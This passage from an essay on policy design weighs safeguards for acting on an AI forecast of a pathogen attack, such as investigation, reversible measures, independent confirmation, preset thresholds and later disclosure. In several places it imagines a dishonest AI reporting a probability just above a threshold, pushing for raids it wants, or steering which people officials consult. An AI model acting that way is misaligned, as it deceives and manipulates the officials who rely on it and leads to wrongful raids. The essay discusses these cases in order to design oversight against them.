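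Unlike Petrov, the officials with the pathogen forecast can't expect the truth to become obvious within half an hour, and they would know far less than he did about what a real attack should look like. Their raid might also save 50,000 people. A policy of dismissing warnings looks wise whenever the warning is false, but one real attack would have made it look insane. Petrov also broke his instructions, so if his success supports any general policy, it is leaving some discretion to people who understand the machine.

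### Letting the forecast start an investigation

The mildest departure from full deference is to let a forecast trigger an investigation but nothing more. Investigators would watch the building, talk to suppliers and look for evidence that could justify a raid without the forecast. This would prevent raids based only on the AI's forecast, and a dishonest AI would gain little from a false one beyond wasting investigators' time.

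How much time officials can afford depends on how far they trust the AI. Suppose the release is equally likely on each of the 60 days, investigators can't stop it while they work, and they always learn the truth in the end. With p as the probability of a plot, and the original figures for the raid, each day of delay costs

p × (50,000 − 2,000) ÷ 60 = 800p deaths.

But the investigation also spares innocent groups a raid, which saves 2,000 × (1 − p) on average. It is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 2.5 × (1 − p) ÷ p days.

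| What officials believe | Longest investigation worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| The AI is reliable, so p is 30% | 6 days |
| There is an even chance that it is reliable, so p is about 15% | 14 days |
| The same, and a raid that a dishonest AI wanted would do extra harm equal to 5,000 deaths | 35 days |

Full trust in the forecast leaves less than a week to investigate. These limits are pessimistic, since police watching a building can often intervene when someone carries a sprayer out of it, but the limits do show that investigating before acting carries risk.

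The rule could become less effective even if nobody breaks it. Investigators who know that the AI gave a probability of 30% may find a locked freezer suspicious, and a judge who knows it may approve a raid on evidence that she would otherwise reject. After a few years, investigators might do little more than confirm the address. One protection is to give the judge the investigators' file without the AI's figure and ask whether the file justifies a raid. Officials would also need to stop agencies from calling an armed entry an inspection.

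### Allowing only what officials can undo

A more permissive rule would let officials act on the forecast at once, as long as the measures were local and reversible. They could hold the group's deliveries, close the building for three days or ask a court to seal the freezer. The rule would still forbid them to destroy the laboratory, use lethal force or strike a target abroad.

The main attraction of this approach is that it hardly delays action. It also limits what a liar can achieve, though three days might be enough for an AI that wanted a particular laboratory closed while it did something else. The tenants can also contest the decision while winning would still be of some help to them.

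"Reversible" needs a careful definition, because police can let a restaurant reopen but can't bring back the customers it lost. A workable definition would cover measures whose harm mostly stops when the measures end. Even then, a closure order depends on force if somebody resists, and an officer sent to seal a freezer may end up shooting someone standing in front of it. Officials would have to decide beforehand that officers should withdraw if they meet such resistance. A closure could also alert plotters, who might release the pathogen early or move it.

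Repeated renewal is the most likely way for a time limit on these orders to weaken. Twenty consecutive three-day closures last the whole 60 days, yet each looks modest to the official who signs it. A cap on total days for each building and person, across all agencies, would prevent this better than a promise to review every order carefully.

### Asking for more confirmation as the harm grows

Engineers of early-warning systems have long tried not to depend on one source. Podvig (1994) explains that the Soviet satellites and radars were meant to complement each other, so that a warning would come from at least two sets of detectors using different physical principles. The Soviet Union never finished the radar network, so it couldn't follow this rule strictly. According to Forden and his co-authors, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite in a different orbit the year after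 Petrov's alarm. Two satellites that see the same missile fields from very different angles won't both be dazzled by the same clouds.

In the pathogen case, a second AI that reads the same purchase records would add little, because forged records could mislead both. A swab from the building's drains would be much better, because forging invoices wouldn't put the organism there. Suppose the swab finds the organism in 80% of real cases and 2% of innocent ones. Officials who half trust the AI, and so start with a 15% probability that the threat is real, would go up to 88% after a positive result and down to 3.5% after a negative one, just below the 4% at which the original raid is worthwhile. They could therefore decide whether to raid on the basis of a single cheap test.

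The demand for confirmation should rise with the harm that the measure would do if there were no plot. One possible scale is this:

| Measure | What officials would need besides the forecast |
|---|---|
| Watching the building | Nothing |
| Closing it for three days | A named official's approval |
| Raiding it and quarantining the street | One confirmation from a source that doesn't use the AI's data |
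| Striking a target abroad | Two such confirmations, and evidence that people can assess without the AI |

The last row keeps the strict rule for the most serious measures. The third row relaxes it by letting officials rely partly on a number they can't check.

A laboratory might need a day or two to test the swab, and recruiting an informant inside the group might take months. If an attack could happen before any second source reports, requiring confirmation amounts to refusing to act. Refusing is probably acceptable when the forecast is of a nuclear strike, for the reasons that favoured Petrov's decision. If the group may release a pathogen tonight, officials would have to fall back on the three-day closure.

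Confirmation from a second source is weaker evidence if that source knows what the first one said. A laboratory technician who knows that the police are waiting outside may read a faint band on a test as positive. The government could send the laboratory unlabelled samples, including some from buildings that nobody suspects, and count how many it reports as positive.

### Setting thresholds before any warning

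Officials who set a threshold after reading about 100,000 possible deaths will be tempted to set it to match the forecast. If a legislature sets it a year earlier, nobody knows yet who will be raided and who will be saved. That makes the choice fairer and the procedure closer to one people could agree to in advance. It also saves time when a forecast arrives, because the legislature has already decided how many wrongful raids to accept.

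A probability threshold set in advance should be the minimum for acting on a forecast, but reaching it should not trigger action automatically, so that forecasts don't become instructions. If the threshold were 30%, the police could not raid a building based on a forecast below that, and an official would still have to decide whether to act on a forecast above it.

A fixed threshold also lets a dishonest forecaster trigger action by reporting a number just above it. If the threshold for a raid is 30%, it can report 31%. Auditors could look for this by comparing the number of forecasts just above and just below the threshold. Forty forecasts between 30% and 32%, with only five between 28% and 30%, would be suspicious. This check would miss an AI that lied only once. Thresholds also need revising whenever the developer changes the model, since a new version might give 30% where the old one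 gave 20%.

A threshold rule would probably degrade most often because officials stop thinking once a forecast passes the threshold. They could easily defend themselves to an inquiry by saying that the forecast was above it.

### An AI that questions the decision

The AI itself could interrupt this habit. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes that an AI asked for advice on a grave decision should point out how grave it is and question how the person has framed it. The AI should also mention options the person hasn't considered, and ask whether more people should be involved or whether the decision can wait for more information.

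In one of its examples, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team fails to rule out that a new model is deceptive. Forethought's preferred answer is that "pause or continue" is too narrow a choice, and that the company could bring in the board, outside auditors and government, or pause for 90 days with stated criteria for resuming. Forethought also suggests that the company work out under what conditions it would pause and publish them to keep itself honest. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which Forethought tested for comparison, mostly gave detailed strategic advice and rarely challenged the decision process. The author spent only a couple of days on the note and calls its conclusions very tentative.

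With the pathogen forecast, an AI that behaved this way might ask why the officials were choosing only between a raid and doing nothing, whether public-health inspectors could go in first, and who would normally have to approve a quarantine. These questions would take a few minutes and could reveal an option the officials had overlooked. Forethought wants the AI to hold back where the questions would merely annoy people, and to be open about it when it raises considerations nobody asked for.

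There is little evidence yet on whether such prompting improves decisions. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, a Behavioural Insights Team study from August 2025, tested 3,793 British and American adults on four scenarios designed to trigger known biases, such as continuing with a project because of the money already spent. Some participants had no AI help, some could ask AI for advice, some saw its advice automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce bias, but the effect depended on the AI's design and on the type of bias. The study did not test decisions about whether to send in armed police.

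A dishonest AI could abuse this role too. It could suggest consulting the colleagues most likely to agree with it, or raise so many questions that officials failed to act on a real warning. Officials would be safer if the questions came from a different AI or a printed checklist. After a hundred warnings, they might also click through the questions without reading them, as people do with cookie notices. That habit would form more slowly if they had to write an answer to one question chosen by a person outside the agency.

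### Expiry, compensation and later disclosure

Some safeguards take effect only after officials have acted, so they don't delay the response. For example, an authorization could expire after 72 hours unless investigators had found new evidence that didn't come from the AI. Without an expiry date, a quarantine might continue only because nobody wanted to be the one who ended it. Renewal could become automatic, so each extension should require approval from a more senior official and stronger evidence than the last.

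Compensation would help the innocent tenants and make the agency bear some of the harm it causes. It can't depend on tenants proving there was no plot, because they rarely could. The simplest rule is to pay everyone who isn't later convicted, though this will sometimes mean paying a plotter. Quarantining 300 people for two weeks at £200 a day each would cost £840,000. The agency's managers would notice that sum if it came out of their own budget, but if it came from a general fund, they might treat it as the price of a raid and stop asking whether the raid was right.

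A law could also require the agency to publish, after perhaps two years, the forecast, the evidence and the names of the people who approved the action. A judge might need to withhold a few details that could still help plotters. But the agency that ordered the raid should not be the one to decide whether to postpone publication on security grounds, because it would have the strongest motive to do so in the cases that went worst.
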